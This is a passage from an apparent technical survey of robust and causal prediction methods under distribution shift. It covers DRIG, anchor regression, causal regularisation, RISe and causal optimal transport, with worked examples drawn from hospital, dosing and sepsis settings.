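The proof resembles the one for anchor regression. The prediction error is a weighted sum $w^\top\varepsilon^e$ whose weights depend on $b$ and $B$ but not on the environment, so $R_e(b)=w^\top S^ew$. Substituting this into the objective gives $w^\top$ times the matrix on the right times $w$, which is the risk under noise with that second-moment matrix.

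Other methods also minimise worst-case risk in this model, but over different sets. In the table, $\mu^e$ is the mean of the noise in environment $e$, and the row for anchor regression assumes that interventions add an independent amount to the noise.

| Method | Upper bound on $\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]$ |
|---|---|
| Least squares on the reference | $S^0$ |
| Least squares on the pooled data | $\sum_e\omega^eS^e$ |
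| Group DRO | $S^m$, if environment $m$ has the largest matrix |
| Anchor regression | $\sum_e\omega^e\big(S^e+(\gamma-1)\mu^e\mu^{e\top}\big)$ |
| DRIG | $S^0+\gamma\sum_e\omega^e(S^e-S^0)$ |
| Causal predictor | No limit on independent shifts of the covariates, if the outcome's noise stays the same |

Anchor regression multiplies only the means by $\gamma$, while DRIG multiplies every difference from the reference. If the environments differ only in their means and the reference has mean zero, the two objectives are identical.

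Without a reference environment, the guarantee can still hold under weaker conditions. Shen and colleagues simulated 10,000 sets of three environments in which no environment qualified as a reference, and these conditions held in 3,480 of them. In general, the objective lies between the worst-case risks of two sets, and these two risks are close when the least perturbed environments are similar.

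### The first example worked through

In the earlier example with correlated noise, $Y=2X+\varepsilon_Y$ and the noise terms had variance 1 and covariance 0.5. The designer chose the largest shift by hand there, but here it comes from a second environment, which adds to $X$ an independent, normally distributed amount $\delta$ with mean 0.5 and variance 1. Each environment has weight 1/2.

For a slope $b$, let $d=b-2$, so the prediction error is $\varepsilon_Y-dX$. The mean square of $\delta$ is $0.5^2+1=1.25$, and the two risks are

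$$R_0=1-d+d^2,\qquad R_1=1-d+2.25d^2.$$

Half of their difference is $0.625d^2$. DRIG therefore minimises $1-d+(1+0.625\gamma)d^2$, and the solution is

$$b=2+\frac{1}{2+1.25\gamma}.$$

This gives 2.5 at $\gamma=0$, $2+1/3.25\approx2.31$ at $\gamma=1$, and $2+1/8.25\approx2.12$ at $\gamma=5$. As $\gamma$ grows, the slope approaches the causal value of 2.

Anchor regression adds a penalty to the pooled risk, $1-d+1.625d^2$. The average error is 0 in the reference environment and $-0.5d$ in the second, so at $\gamma=5$ the penalty is $4\times\tfrac12\times0.25d^2=0.5d^2$. The penalised risk is smallest at $b=2+1/4.25\approx2.24$. Group DRO minimises the larger of the two risks, which is always $R_1$, so its solution is $b=2+1/4.5\approx2.22$.

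Each of these slopes has the form $2+1/(2+2s)$, where $s$ is the largest mean-square shift of $X$ in the method's uncertainty set. The last four columns give the expected squared error when the test shift has the mean square shown.

| Method | $s$ | Slope | No shift | 1.25 | 3.125 | 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, reference | 0 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.53 | 3.88 |
| Least squares, pooled | 0.625 | 2.31 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 1.97 |
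| Anchor regression, $\gamma=5$ | 1.125 | 2.24 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Group DRO | 1.25 | 2.22 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.44 |
| DRIG, $\gamma=5$ | 3.125 | 2.12 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Causal predictor | No limit | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With no shift, DRIG's error is 19% higher than that of least squares on the reference, and the causal predictor's is 33% higher. DRIG has a lower error than the causal predictor until the mean-square shift reaches 7.25, more than twice the limit it was designed for.

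The strength parameter $\gamma$ has a different scale in DRIG and anchor regression, and with one covariate whose average moves, this is the only difference between the two methods. In DRIG, $\gamma=5$ allows 2.5 times the mean-square shift of the second environment because the reference has half the weight. Anchor regression would also return 2.12 here with $\gamma=21$.

DRIG can still use differences between environments when their averages are equal, but anchor regression cannot. If $\delta$ had mean 0 and variance 1.25, DRIG's slopes would be the same as before, but anchor regression would return 2.31 for every $\gamma$, because the average error would be zero in both environments.

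When more than one covariate can shift, the way the training environments differ can also affect which directions of shift are protected against. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a single additional environment perturbs two covariates. If it adds a fixed amount to each, larger values of $\gamma$ extend the protection only to shifts in the same proportion. If the amounts also vary from case to case, larger values of $\gamma$ in general extend the protection in every direction.

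For the two districts whose patients differed in both distance and frailty, anchor regression could only guard against shifts in which distance and frailty changed in a fixed ratio. If the two variables also varied more, and independently of each other, among the far district's patients than among the other district's, DRIG's set would grow to include larger changes in either variable alone.

DRIG's model can also represent a hospital that admits frail patients first. Anchor regression treats this as a change in $B$, but DRIG treats the effect of frailty on delay as part of the noise. The set includes such a hospital only if some training environment also had more variable noise in the outcome. Otherwise the bound excludes any new correlation between the noise in delay and the noise in severity, whatever the value of $\gamma$.

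### What a very large γ recovers

As $\gamma$ grows, DRIG favors coefficients that make the weighted average gradient of the risk across environments equal to the gradient in the reference. The gradient is $-2\,\mathbb{E}[X(Y-b^\top X)]$, which is $-2$ times the average product of each covariate with the prediction error. With two environments, this average product must be the same in both. In the example, $\mathbb{E}[X^2]$ rises from 1 to 2.25 and $\mathbb{E}[XY]$ from 2.5 to 5, so the coefficient that meets this condition is the ratio of the increases, $2.5/1.25=2$, which is the causal slope. This two-environment calculation is an earlier method called the causal Dantzig.

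The limit is the causal predictor if interventions affect all the covariates without changing the outcome's mechanism or the hidden causes. Two environments can be enough for any number of covariates if the second perturbs all of them in sufficiently varied ways. Anchor regression and instrumental variables use only differences in means, so they need at least as many environments as covariates.

If the environments don't perturb every covariate, several coefficient vectors may satisfy the gradient condition. DRIG then approaches the one with the lowest reference risk, which may rely on an effect of the outcome that didn't change across the training environments. If every training hospital uses the same marker machine, for example, the gradient condition doesn't rule out relying on the marker, and neither do the tests for invariant sets.

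Interventions on the outcome can also move the limit away from the causal predictor. In Shen and colleagues' second example, the second environment shifts $Y$ as well as $X$. The outcome's shift has a mean square of 0.06, and its average product with the shift of $X$ is 0.15. The excess risk is now

$$R_1-R_0=0.06-0.30d+1.25d^2,$$

which is smallest at $d=0.12$, so the slope approaches 2.12 rather than 2. For prediction this is an improvement. Under a test shift with ten times these mean squares and products, the slope of 2.12 has an error of 1.31, against 1.60 for the causal slope.

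If the outcome affects a covariate, the limit may not be causal, even when the shifts of the outcome and the covariates are independent. Suppose the only covariate is the marker $M:=Y+\zeta$, and a second hospital adds variance $u$ to severity and variance $m$ to the machine's noise. The excess risk of the prediction $bM$ is $(1-b)^2u+b^2m$, which is smallest at $b=u/(u+m)$. The marker has no effect on severity, so its causal coefficient is 0, but the limit is 1/2 when $u=m$ and 0.1 when $u=m/9$. Shen and colleagues prove a bound on this discrepancy that shrinks as the interventions on the outcome become weaker.

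If the outcome affects none of the covariates, independent shifts of the outcome don't distort the coefficients, although the worst-case risk then grows without bound. Changes in hidden causes usually distort them. If only frailty varies between the districts, DRIG's slope on delay approaches 3, as anchor regression's did, although the causal effect is 1. The prediction guarantee holds in all these cases because it doesn't require the limiting coefficients to be causal.

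### Causal regularisation

A closely related method came slightly earlier. Kania and Wit (2022), in *Causal Regularization*, use one observational environment and one shifted environment, without recording what caused the shift. Their objective is

$$\tfrac12\big(R_1+R_0\big)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big(R_1-R_0\big),\qquad\lambda\ge0.$$

With equal weights, this is DRIG's objective with $\gamma=1+\lambda$, so $\lambda=4$ also gives the slope of 2.12. They proved that this objective equals the worst-case risk over shifts whose mean square is up to $(1+\lambda)/2$ times that of the observed shift. Their model excludes direct shifts of the outcome, which they say would interfere with identifying the causal effects. DRIG's guarantee covers such shifts because it concerns only the risk. According to Shen and colleagues, Kennerberg and Wit extended causal regularisation to several environments in 2023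 but still excluded interventions on the outcome and on hidden variables.

Both methods need one environment to be calmer than the other, but often neither of two hospitals is. Suppose two uncorrelated covariates have mean squares of 3 and 1 in one hospital and 1 and 3 in the other. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the errors in their coefficients, and suppose the outcome's noise behaves the same way in both hospitals. The risk difference is then $2d_1^2-2d_2^2$. This term in Kania and Wit's objective would fall as the error in the second coefficient grew, and the objective would have no minimum once $\lambda$ exceeded 2. DRIG uses the smaller risk as its baseline, so its penalty can't be negative, but it is zero whenever $d_1$ and $d_2$ are equal in size, however large they are.

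Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* by changing the sign of the negative part, which makes the penalty proportional to $2d_1^2+2d_2^2$. More generally, they take the difference between the covariates' second-moment matrices and replace its eigenvalues with their absolute values. The penalty is smallest at the coefficients where the gradients of the two risks are equal. If several coefficient vectors satisfy this condition, centring the penalty on any of them gives the same penalty.

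The guarantee from Berarducci and colleagues does not require a causal model, linear or otherwise. It covers every distribution whose second-moment matrix for the covariates and outcome is at most the training average plus $\gamma/2$ times the modified difference. This bound can also include distributions that no plausible intervention would produce. The differences between the training hospitals determine the set's shape, but like a distance ball, the set may include hospitals where the outcome's own mechanism has changed. Berarducci and colleagues recover a causal interpretation only by assuming that the average outcome given its direct causes is the same in both environments, and that the average product of each covariate with the causal predictor's error is also the same.

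### Invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation

Two other methods penalise different kinds of disagreement among environments. Invariant risk minimisation (Arjovsky and colleagues, 2019) looks for covariates, or features computed from them, for which the same predictor is best in every environment. In the version that Shen and colleagues describe, the penalty is the average, over environments, of the gap between the predictor's risk and the lowest risk achievable with those covariates. Hidden confounding can make this goal unsuitable. In the example with correlated noise, the best slope is 2.50 in the reference environment and 2.22 in the second, so a strong enough penalty removes $X$, and the error rises to at least 7. Risk extrapolation (Krueger and colleagues, 2021) penalises the variance of the risks across environments. Even under hidden confounding, the causal predictor has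 equal risks as long as no intervention reaches the outcome or the hidden causes, but other predictors may have equal risks too. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) describes a case in which several predictors, including the causal one, have equal risks. In the example of two hospitals with opposite patterns of variation, any predictor with $d_1=d_2$ has equal risks. Shen and colleagues point out that neither method comes with a guarantee for shifts of limited size.

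### Making environments from a single distribution

When the records come from one source and have no environment labels, Yang and colleagues create synthetic environments by weighting patients according to the predictor's own output. They assume that the outcome's mechanism is $Y:=g_0(X)+\varepsilon$, where the noise has mean zero and is independent of the causal prediction $g_0(X)$. The causal predictor's error is then $\varepsilon$, so its average squared error is the same at every level of prediction, and changing how many patients fall at each level leaves its risk unchanged.

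Other predictors usually lack this property. To measure how far a predictor $g$ departs from it, let $R=(Y-g(X))^2$ be the squared error and $\bar R$ its average. For each threshold $t$, one can compare the squared error accumulated by patients with predictions up to $t$ with the amount expected if errors were equally large at every level. The penalty averages the squared discrepancies over the distribution of predictions:

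$$T(g)=\int\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\mathbb{1}\{g(X)\le t\}\big]-\bar R\,P\big(g(X)\le t\big)\Big)^2\,dP_g(t).$$

This is, up to a scale factor, the Cramér–von Mises distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distribution functions are. It is zero exactly when every reweighting by predicted value gives the same risk. The method minimises $\mathbb{E}[R]+\lambda T(g)$.

This objective is also a kind of worst-case risk. Each patient gets a weight that depends on the rank of the patient's prediction, and the objective equals the maximum, over these weights, of the reweighted risk minus a penalty. The penalty increases with the steepness of the weights and decreases with $\lambda$.

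Suppose the average squared error is 1.5 in the half of patients with lower predictions and 0.5 in the other half. The overall risk is 1 and $T(g)=1/48$. At $\lambda=4$, the opponent's best weights fall from 1.5 for the lowest prediction to 0.5 for the highest. They raise the risk to 1.17 and incur a penalty of 0.08, so the objective is 1.08. Above $\lambda=8$, some of the weights would be negative, which is impossible in a real population, so the objective is then an upper bound on the worst case over real populations.

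The set covers hospitals with a different mix of predicted severities, provided that the patients at each level are like those in the training data. It excludes hospitals with a new marker machine, which changes the distribution of severity given the covariates. So at a finite $\lambda$, the guarantee doesn't cover the shift that did the most damage in the infection example. Protection against that shift depends on recovering the causal predictor, which requires a further assumption.

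### The orthogonality condition

As $\lambda$ grows, the method selects the predictor with the lowest risk among those with $T(g)=0$. For any such predictor, expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g(X))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2]+\mathbb{E}\big[(g(X)-g_0(X))^2\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}[g(X)\varepsilon].$$

If $\mathbb{E}[g(X)\varepsilon]=0$ for every predictor with $T(g)=0$, the last term vanishes and the causal predictor has the lowest risk. Yang and colleagues call this requirement orthogonality. It fails if some predictor has equally large errors at every level and is correlated with the outcome's noise. This can happen when the predictor uses a covariate that shares a hidden cause with the outcome.

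Jointly normal data can violate the condition even without a hidden cause. The errors of least squares are then independent of the covariates, so least squares has both the lowest risk and zero penalty, and the method returns it for every $\lambda$. In the infection example with a linear mechanism and normal noise, the method would return the regression on all five covariates, which did badly when the marker machine drifted. We can't tell from one distribution whether orthogonality holds. Yang and colleagues provide a test of whether errors are equally large at every level, but a predictor can pass it without being causal.

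Their linear simulation avoids the problem by using noise with two separate peaks. One covariate causes the outcome and the other is an effect of it. Least squares had an error of 2.86 on the training distribution, but 8.93 to 13.86 after three changes to the effect's mechanism. With a very large penalty, the error stayed between 4.01 and 4.03 throughout, close to the causal predictor's 4.01.

A nonlinear simulation with a neural network was less successful. The highest error across three similar changes fell from 5.01 to 2.30 at the best penalty, while the causal predictor's error was about 1. The fitted function was closest to the causal one at penalties of 100 and 500, and farther from it at larger penalties. One explanation Yang and colleagues consider is that, in a finite sample, another function can by chance have a smaller estimated penalty than the causal predictor.

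When several environments are available, the method computes the penalty within each one and averages the results. Differences among the environments can then replace orthogonality if every predictor other than the causal one has unequal errors across its predictions in at least one environment. In the linear simulation, an added anchor variable weakly perturbed the effect's mechanism. The worst error over the three changes was 12.68 for DRIG, 6.56 for anchor regression and 4.11 for the averaged penalty, with each method's settings chosen using the test results.

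The designer can also add the averaged penalty to DRIG's objective. For linear predictors in DRIG's model with $\gamma\ge1$, the sum is an upper bound on both DRIG's worst-case risk and the worst-case value for the reweightings. A low sum therefore limits the damage from either kind of change alone, but not from both together. In the simulation with the weak anchor, adding DRIG did not improve on the averaged penalty alone.

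## How can changes be limited without assuming linear relations?

Anchor regression and DRIG need only averages of squares and products to calculate a worst case, because their models are linear. If the mechanisms can have any shape, the designer needs another way to limit how far they change. Some methods limit density ratios, others limit how far records can move from their original values, and one sets a range for each number in the structural equations.

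### A ball on the targets alone

Singh and colleagues call their method RISe, for "Robustness with Intersection Sets". Let $Z$ be the intervention targets, $V$ the remaining variables and $\nu$ a new distribution for the targets. The uncertainty set is

$$\mathcal{U}=\big\{\nu(z)\,p(v\mid z)\;:\;D(\nu\,\|\,p_Z)\le\rho\big\}.$$

This simple form requires that there is no hidden confounding and that the targets have no direct causes. Under those conditions, the training data determine every member of the set. If a target had direct causes, the designer would have to bound its distribution separately for each combination of those causes' values. Singh and colleagues define a set with these separate bounds but leave training predictors on it to future work.

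For f-divergences, this set is the intersection of an ordinary distance ball and the set of all interventions on the targets. The fixed factors cancel from the density ratio, so the joint distribution moves as far from the training distribution as the distribution of the targets does.

In their experiments, Singh and colleagues require $\nu(z)/p(z)\le1/\alpha$, so each distribution in the set describes a subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the training population.

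### From a search over distributions to a search over one number

Let $L(z)=\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid Z=z]$ be the average loss among cases with target value $z$. The opponent cannot change $L$, only how often each value of $z$ occurs. This amounts to choosing weights $h(z)=\nu(z)/p(z)$ that lie between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and average 1. For any number $\eta$,

$$\mathbb{E}[h(Z)L(Z)]=\eta+\mathbb{E}\big[h(Z)(L(Z)-\eta)\big]\le\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L(Z)-\eta)_+\big],$$

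where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The equality holds because the weights average 1. The inequality gives the largest possible weight to every value with a loss above $\eta$ and no weight to the rest. If $\eta$ is the loss that separates the worst share $\alpha$ of the population from the others, the opponent can reach this bound. The worst-case risk is therefore

$$\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L(Z)-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

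In the clinic with three variables, the average loss is 0.06 for young patients and 0.22 for the 30% who are old. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\eta$ between these two losses, the expression is $\eta+0.5(0.22-\eta)$. It is smallest at $\eta=0.06$, where it equals 0.14. This is the worst rate found earlier, which occurs when half the patients are old.

We have to average the losses within each age group before applying the formula. If we put each patient's own loss (0 or 1) into the formula in place of $L(Z)$, the minimum is 0.18, which is the earlier worst case for the joint distribution.

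The same formula can evaluate an untried treatment policy if each outcome is weighted by the treatment's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the new policy gives everyone the drug, a young patient who took it gets a weight of 5, because only 20% of young patients did, and an old patient who took it gets 1.25. Patients who did not take it get zero. The adverse rates become 0.10 for the young and 0.20 for the old, so the worst rate at $\alpha=0.6$ is 0.15, compared with 0.14 for the present policy. If the shift could leave the clinic with only old patients, the new policy would be safer, with a worst rate of 0.20 against 0.22. The ranking changes at $\alpha=0.45$, where two thirds of the worst subpopulation are old.

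When a target is continuous, such as exact age, few patients share a value, so $L(z)$ is hard to estimate. Singh and colleagues use an estimator from Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2019), which assumes that the average loss changes smoothly with the target and gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk. The estimator has one auxiliary variable for every ordered pair of records, or 4 million variables for 2,000 records.

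### When RISe changes the predictor

RISe can improve on ordinary training only if the family of predictors is too narrow. When the predictor's inputs include all the targets, the outcome has the same distribution given those inputs throughout the set. The conditional mean then minimizes expected squared error for every member of the set, and ordinary training finds it with a flexible enough model and enough data. Singh and colleagues prove this for the special case where nothing is downstream of the outcome.

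In their simulation, Singh and colleagues fit straight lines through the origin to a curved relation. The outcome has one cause and one effect among the covariates, and the cause is negative in a minority of the 2,000 training records. As the share of negative cases in the test data rose from 20% to 90%, ordinary training did best at first and then got worse. A ball on all the variables gave high errors. The linear predictor based on the cause alone also got worse, because the theorem that guarantees the causal predictor's robustness assumes that the predictor fits the true relation. RISe with a ball on the cause had low error for both small and large shifts. However, every method was tuned separately for each test distribution, which nobody could do in practice.

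### Two tests in healthcare

Singh and colleagues also tested RISe on dosing decisions for warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The dataset includes the right dose for each of its 5,528 patients, so the true accuracy of any dosing policy is known. They fitted a policy by linear regression and estimated its accuracy in populations with progressively more patients whose race was recorded as unknown, a group for which the policy did worse.

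With $\alpha=0.8$, RISe estimated the policy's accuracy with a lower mean squared error than an estimate that assumed no shift (about 0.1), a ball on all the variables (about 0.7), and a method that corrected only for the change of policy. The experimenters shifted race, which was also the variable named as the target, so this is evidence for the method when the designer has named the right target.

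The other test used a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A simulated patient has four vital signs and may be diabetic, which gives 1,440 possible states. Treatments combine antibiotics, ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward is 1 for discharge and $-1$ for death. The designer expects the proportion of diabetics and the fluctuations in their glucose to differ elsewhere, so RISe lets only the glucose transitions change. These transitions do have direct causes, and RISe bounds them separately for each state and treatment.

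| Method ($\alpha=0.8$ for the robust ones) | Estimated value of the treatment policy |
|---|---|
| No shift | $-0.037$ |
| Ball on the whole state | $-0.939$ |
| RISe, glucose only | $-0.662$ |

The ball's estimate is close to $-1$, the lowest possible value, so a hospital can learn little about the policy from it. RISe's estimate is less extreme, but it varied more between the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.148, compared with 0.006 for the ball. Singh and colleagues didn't compare either estimate with the policy's value in a simulator whose glucose dynamics had changed. The result shows that RISe is less pessimistic here, a weaker finding than its gain in accuracy for warfarin.

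### Moving records along the arrows

Unlike a limit on density ratios, a Wasserstein ball allows the target distribution to contain new values. However, an ordinary transport plan, which specifies how records move to those values, ignores causal structure. For example, it could raise doses only for patients whose infections later turned out to be severe.

Cheridito and Eckstein introduced a distance in 2023 that forbids such plans. For each variable $i$, the new value must have the form

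$$X'_i=g_i\big(X_i,\;X_{\mathrm{pa}(i)},\;X'_{\mathrm{pa}(i)},\;U_i\big),$$

where $U_i$ is independent noise. The new value may depend on the variable's old value and on the old and new values of its direct causes. A similar formula must hold in the other direction, from new records to old. In the infection example, a patient's new dose may depend on the old dose and on age, but not on severity. The distance between two distributions is the lowest average cost among the plans that obey these rules.

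*Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (Visentin and Cheridito, 2025) shows why the extra rules matter. Two distributions can be almost identical in Wasserstein distance and still differ greatly in how well the outcome can be predicted. In the paper's example, a covariate $X$ is equally likely to be $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, and the outcome is its sign, 1 or $-1$. However small $\varepsilon$ is, $X$ predicts the outcome perfectly. Moving every $X$ to 0 without changing the outcomes shifts the distribution by only $\varepsilon$ in ordinary Wasserstein distance, but $X$ then carries no information, and the smallest possible squared error rises from 0 to 1.

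The graph-respecting distance, by contrast, stays near 1 as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0. Once $X$ is 0, the outcome must be a fair coin toss whatever the old value of $X$ was, so the plan has to change half of the outcomes by 2. Visentin and Cheridito prove that under this distance, the lowest expected loss of predictors based on direct causes changes continuously. Their theorem covers losses that are convex in the prediction and do not vary too sharply with the outcome.

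They also extend the minimax theorem for causal predictors to losses other than squared error. Their version requires interventions to keep the direct causes within the range of values seen in training. They say the earlier theorem by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also needs this condition.

The result can be used to generate synthetic training data. Visentin and Cheridito build a generator, called a G-causal normalizing flow, that turns random noise into records one variable at a time, using only that variable's direct causes. The user supplies the graph and the model learns the equations. They tested it on random linear models with ten variables, two of them outcomes. Predictors that used only direct causes stayed stable under interventions whichever generator had produced their training data, but their worst-case errors were clearly higher when the generator had ignored the graph. Ordinary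 predictors had lower worst-case errors than these under weak interventions, and Visentin and Cheridito accept that ordinary predictors can be close to optimal when shifts are mild.

### Keeping the equations as well as the graph

A graph shows that age affects education but not how strongly. Suppose both variables are standardised and

$$A:=U_A,\qquad E:=\alpha A+U_E,$$

where $\alpha$ is now a coefficient and the noise terms are independent. Adding $0.3A$ to every person's education raises the coefficient by 0.3. The root-mean-square cost of this change is 0.3, so a graph-respecting set with that radius includes it, even if age hardly affected education before.

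The structural causal optimal transport of Ehyaei and colleagues excludes this change at every radius. Its set contains only distributions that the original equations can produce from independent noise. Transport takes place in the noise:

1. Calculate the noise terms of each record by subtracting from each variable the value that its equation predicts.
2. Move the distribution of each noise term separately, at a cost that depends on how far it moves.
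3. Put the new noise through the original equations.

A population one unit older is then at distance 1, and its education changes with age as the equation requires. The coefficient cannot rise by 0.3, because the noise in education would then depend on age. For the same radius, the structural set lies inside the graph-respecting set, which lies inside the ordinary Wasserstein ball.

The structural set permits only altered noise, one of the forms of change described earlier. Its definition also doesn't list intervention targets, so the outcome's noise may shift as much as any other variable's. The set therefore includes the hospital with inexplicably severe infections again, unless the designer also fixes the distribution of the outcome's noise.

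### The relaxed version and its algorithm

If two distributions both satisfy the equations exactly, the structural distance is simple to calculate, because the problem splits into a separate one for each noise term. Real samples rarely satisfy them exactly, since estimated noise terms are always slightly correlated. Ehyaei and colleagues therefore allow any transport plan $\pi$ and add a penalty for dependence:

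$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[c^p]+\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\otimes).$$

Here $c$ is the transport cost, $p\ge1$ is a fixed power, and $\pi_\otimes$ is the plan that moves each noise term as $\pi$ does but independently of the others. At $\tau=0$ this is ordinary transport, and as $\tau$ grows it approaches the structural version. The relaxed set always contains the structural one, so its worst case is at least as severe.

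The penalty is a difference of two convex functions. The algorithm first estimates the equations and calculates the noise terms. It then repeatedly replaces the subtracted function with a straight-line approximation at the current plan and solves the resulting convex problem with Sinkhorn's method, which rescales the plan until it matches the required distributions. In general, algorithms of this type are guaranteed only to reach a point where no small change improves the result.

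Ehyaei and colleagues present the relaxation as a way to handle large problems, but the algorithm as written stores a cost for every combination of noise values in the two samples. With 100 records in each sample and four variables, it would store $10^{16}$ costs. The algorithm also measures the distance between two given distributions, whereas a designer needs to find the worst distribution within a radius. Doing that efficiently would require a dual formula like the one for RISe, and Ehyaei and colleagues list deriving one as future work.

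If the equations are continuous and the data are bounded, small errors in the estimated equations provably cause only small errors in the relaxed distance. Accurate enough estimates can keep the error in the distance within any chosen tolerance, but they must be accurate at every point, and the proof doesn't establish how many records this requires.

A separate result concerns sampling error rather than shifts between hospitals. The radius an ordinary Wasserstein ball needs to contain the true distribution shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ records and $d$ variables. With ten variables, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as many records. If the equations are known, each noise term is one-dimensional, and $p=1$, the structural radius shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many records.

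The only experiment uses the model of age and education. Ehyaei and colleagues varied $\alpha$ between $-1$ and 1, generated 10,000 distributions from each set, and recorded the largest average of several functions. The table shows how much higher the graph-respecting worst case was than the structural one.

| Function | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| $(A-E)^2$ | 5.5% | 29.6% |
| $A^2+E^2$ | 2.5% | 11.2% |
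| $(A+E)^2$ | 1.1% | 1.9% |

The benefit of knowing the equations depends heavily on the loss. These figures are rough, because random sampling can miss the worst case and the sample of distributions that respect the graph included only normal ones. Ehyaei and colleagues trained no predictor and used no real data.

### Ranges for the numbers in the equations

A designer who is unsure of the equations can write down a range for each number in them. Avery and colleagues do this for contextual bandits, problems in which a policy chooses an action for each case and the records show only the outcome of the action taken. An uncertain variable $W$ with direct causes $z_1,\dots,z_k$ has the equation

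$$W=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_jz_j+(\epsilon+\mu)\sigma,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the training noise. The coefficients $\beta_j$, the intercept $\beta_0$ and the numbers $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which change the mean and spread of the noise, each lie in an interval. The intercept and $\mu$ have the same effect, so only one of them needs to vary.

The intervals can come from published studies or from the data. Avery and colleagues fit the equations to each training environment and use the smallest and largest estimates of each parameter as the ends of its interval. If a coefficient is estimated as 0.05 in one city and 0.10 in another, its interval is $[0.05,0.10]$. An interval that includes zero also allows the corresponding arrow to be absent.

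Giving each coefficient its own interval includes combinations that no environment has. Suppose a treatment acts on the outcome through one intermediate variable. The coefficients on the two arrows are 0.5 and 2 in one city, and 1 and 1 in another. The total effect is 1 in both cities, but the intervals allow any total effect from 0.5 to 2. Avery and colleagues assume that the worst values of all the mechanisms can occur together. This makes the set more conservative, but also lets them find the worst mechanisms before they look for a policy.

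The method uses a commercial solver to find those mechanisms. It replaces products of unknown numbers with new bounded variables and, for yes-or-no variables, approximates the logistic curve with straight segments. Because its equations are additive, it lacks much of the freedom that RISe allows. Policy learning worked best on linear data and less well as the relations became more curved.

### How the ranges compare with balls

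Avery and colleagues compared their method with two others based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. One uses a single ball around the joint distribution, and the other has separate radii for the covariates and the outcome. They used simulated data and a field experiment in which different letters encouraged people to vote in Michigan's 2006 primary election. The reward was a vote minus the printing cost, which the researchers varied by city. They learned most of the causal graph from the data and used five cities for testing.

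The ranges gave the least biased estimates of a policy's worst-case reward on both datasets. For the Michigan data, however, the "true" worst case was the lowest reward in any observed city. This benchmark favours a set built from differences between cities over a ball meant to cover unobserved places.

The advantage was smaller for learning a policy. On the Michigan data, the ranges did no better than the balls, and slightly worse at some sample sizes. Avery and colleagues explain that fewer mechanisms matter for this task. If the patients in a city get older, a policy's average reward may fall, but the best action for a patient of a given age stays the same. On the simulated data, the method with two radii failed to converge, and the single ball also failed after the researchers added a little noise.

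The ranges took less than an hour on an ordinary processor. With the single ball, evaluation took a few minutes and learning took up to two hours. Evaluation with two radii took up to 23 hours. Errors in the graph made the estimates from the ranges more variable, because a wrong arrow can worsen them a lot or hardly at all.

### Choosing between the methods

Another transport method is easier to compute because it uses less causal knowledge. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) requires only that new covariates do not depend on old outcomes once the old covariates are known. It adds an entropy penalty that excludes discrete distributions and derives a dual formula for the worst case. The training algorithm reaches an approximately stationary point, and halving the tolerance takes about 16 times as many iterations and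 32 times as many samples. The outcome's mechanism may change within the radius, so the set protects against some shifts that an intervention set would leave out.

| Method | What the designer supplies | What the set excludes | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISe | Targets without direct causes, minimum share | Changes in other mechanisms, new target values | One-number search if targets take few values, otherwise a variable for each pair of records |
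| Graph-respecting transport | Graph, radius | Distributions that break the graph | Ehyaei and colleagues found no direct method |
| Structural causal transport | Graph, known or estimated equations, radius | New equations, dependent noise | Algorithm for the distance, no dual for the worst case |
| Zhang and Wang | Covariates and outcome, radius, strength of entropy penalty | Covariates that depend on old outcomes, distributions without a density | Dual and gradient algorithm |
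| Ranges on equations | Graph, form of the equations, intervals | Numbers outside the intervals, other forms | Commercial solver, under an hour in the tests |

The methods that use a causal graph all assume no hidden confounders, but anchor regression and DRIG allow them. In the infection example, unrecorded frailty would therefore be a reason to keep a linear method even if the relations were somewhat curved.

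RISe in its simple form cannot include the marker machine that reads 6 units high, because the marker has a direct cause, severity. A structural transport set with a radius of 6 includes it, but also lets severity itself shift by 6 units for no reason. With ranges, the designer can let the marker's intercept vary from 0 to 6 and keep the equation for severity fixed. If every training hospital uses the same machine, the upper limit has to come from knowledge of laboratory machines.

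The best predictor can depend on that limit. If the machine drifts by $m$ units, the regression on all five covariates has an expected squared error of $1/3+m^2/9$, while the stable blanket's error is 0.50 for any drift. The regression on all five therefore has the smaller worst-case risk if the drift cannot exceed about 1.2 units.

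## How are the targets, directions and sizes of plausible changes chosen?

Someone who knows laboratory machines has to supply the limit on how far the marker machine may drift. Every method so far needs some input of this kind, which designers can get from people who know the setting, from differences among past datasets, or from a new site's records once they become available.

### Asking people who know the setting

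A hospital pharmacist will know how doctors choose a dose and what might change their choices, but probably has no opinion about $\gamma$. The designer can therefore go through the causal model one mechanism at a time, asking what determines it, whether it has differed between sites or years, and what could change it next. If nobody can think of a reason for a mechanism to change, the designer keeps it fixed. Writing down that reasoning lets someone revisit it when circumstances change.

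People also find it easier to judge sizes in familiar units. In the two-district example, a manager who thinks patients of the most remote hospital might arrive about 2.2 units late has in effect chosen $\gamma=5$.

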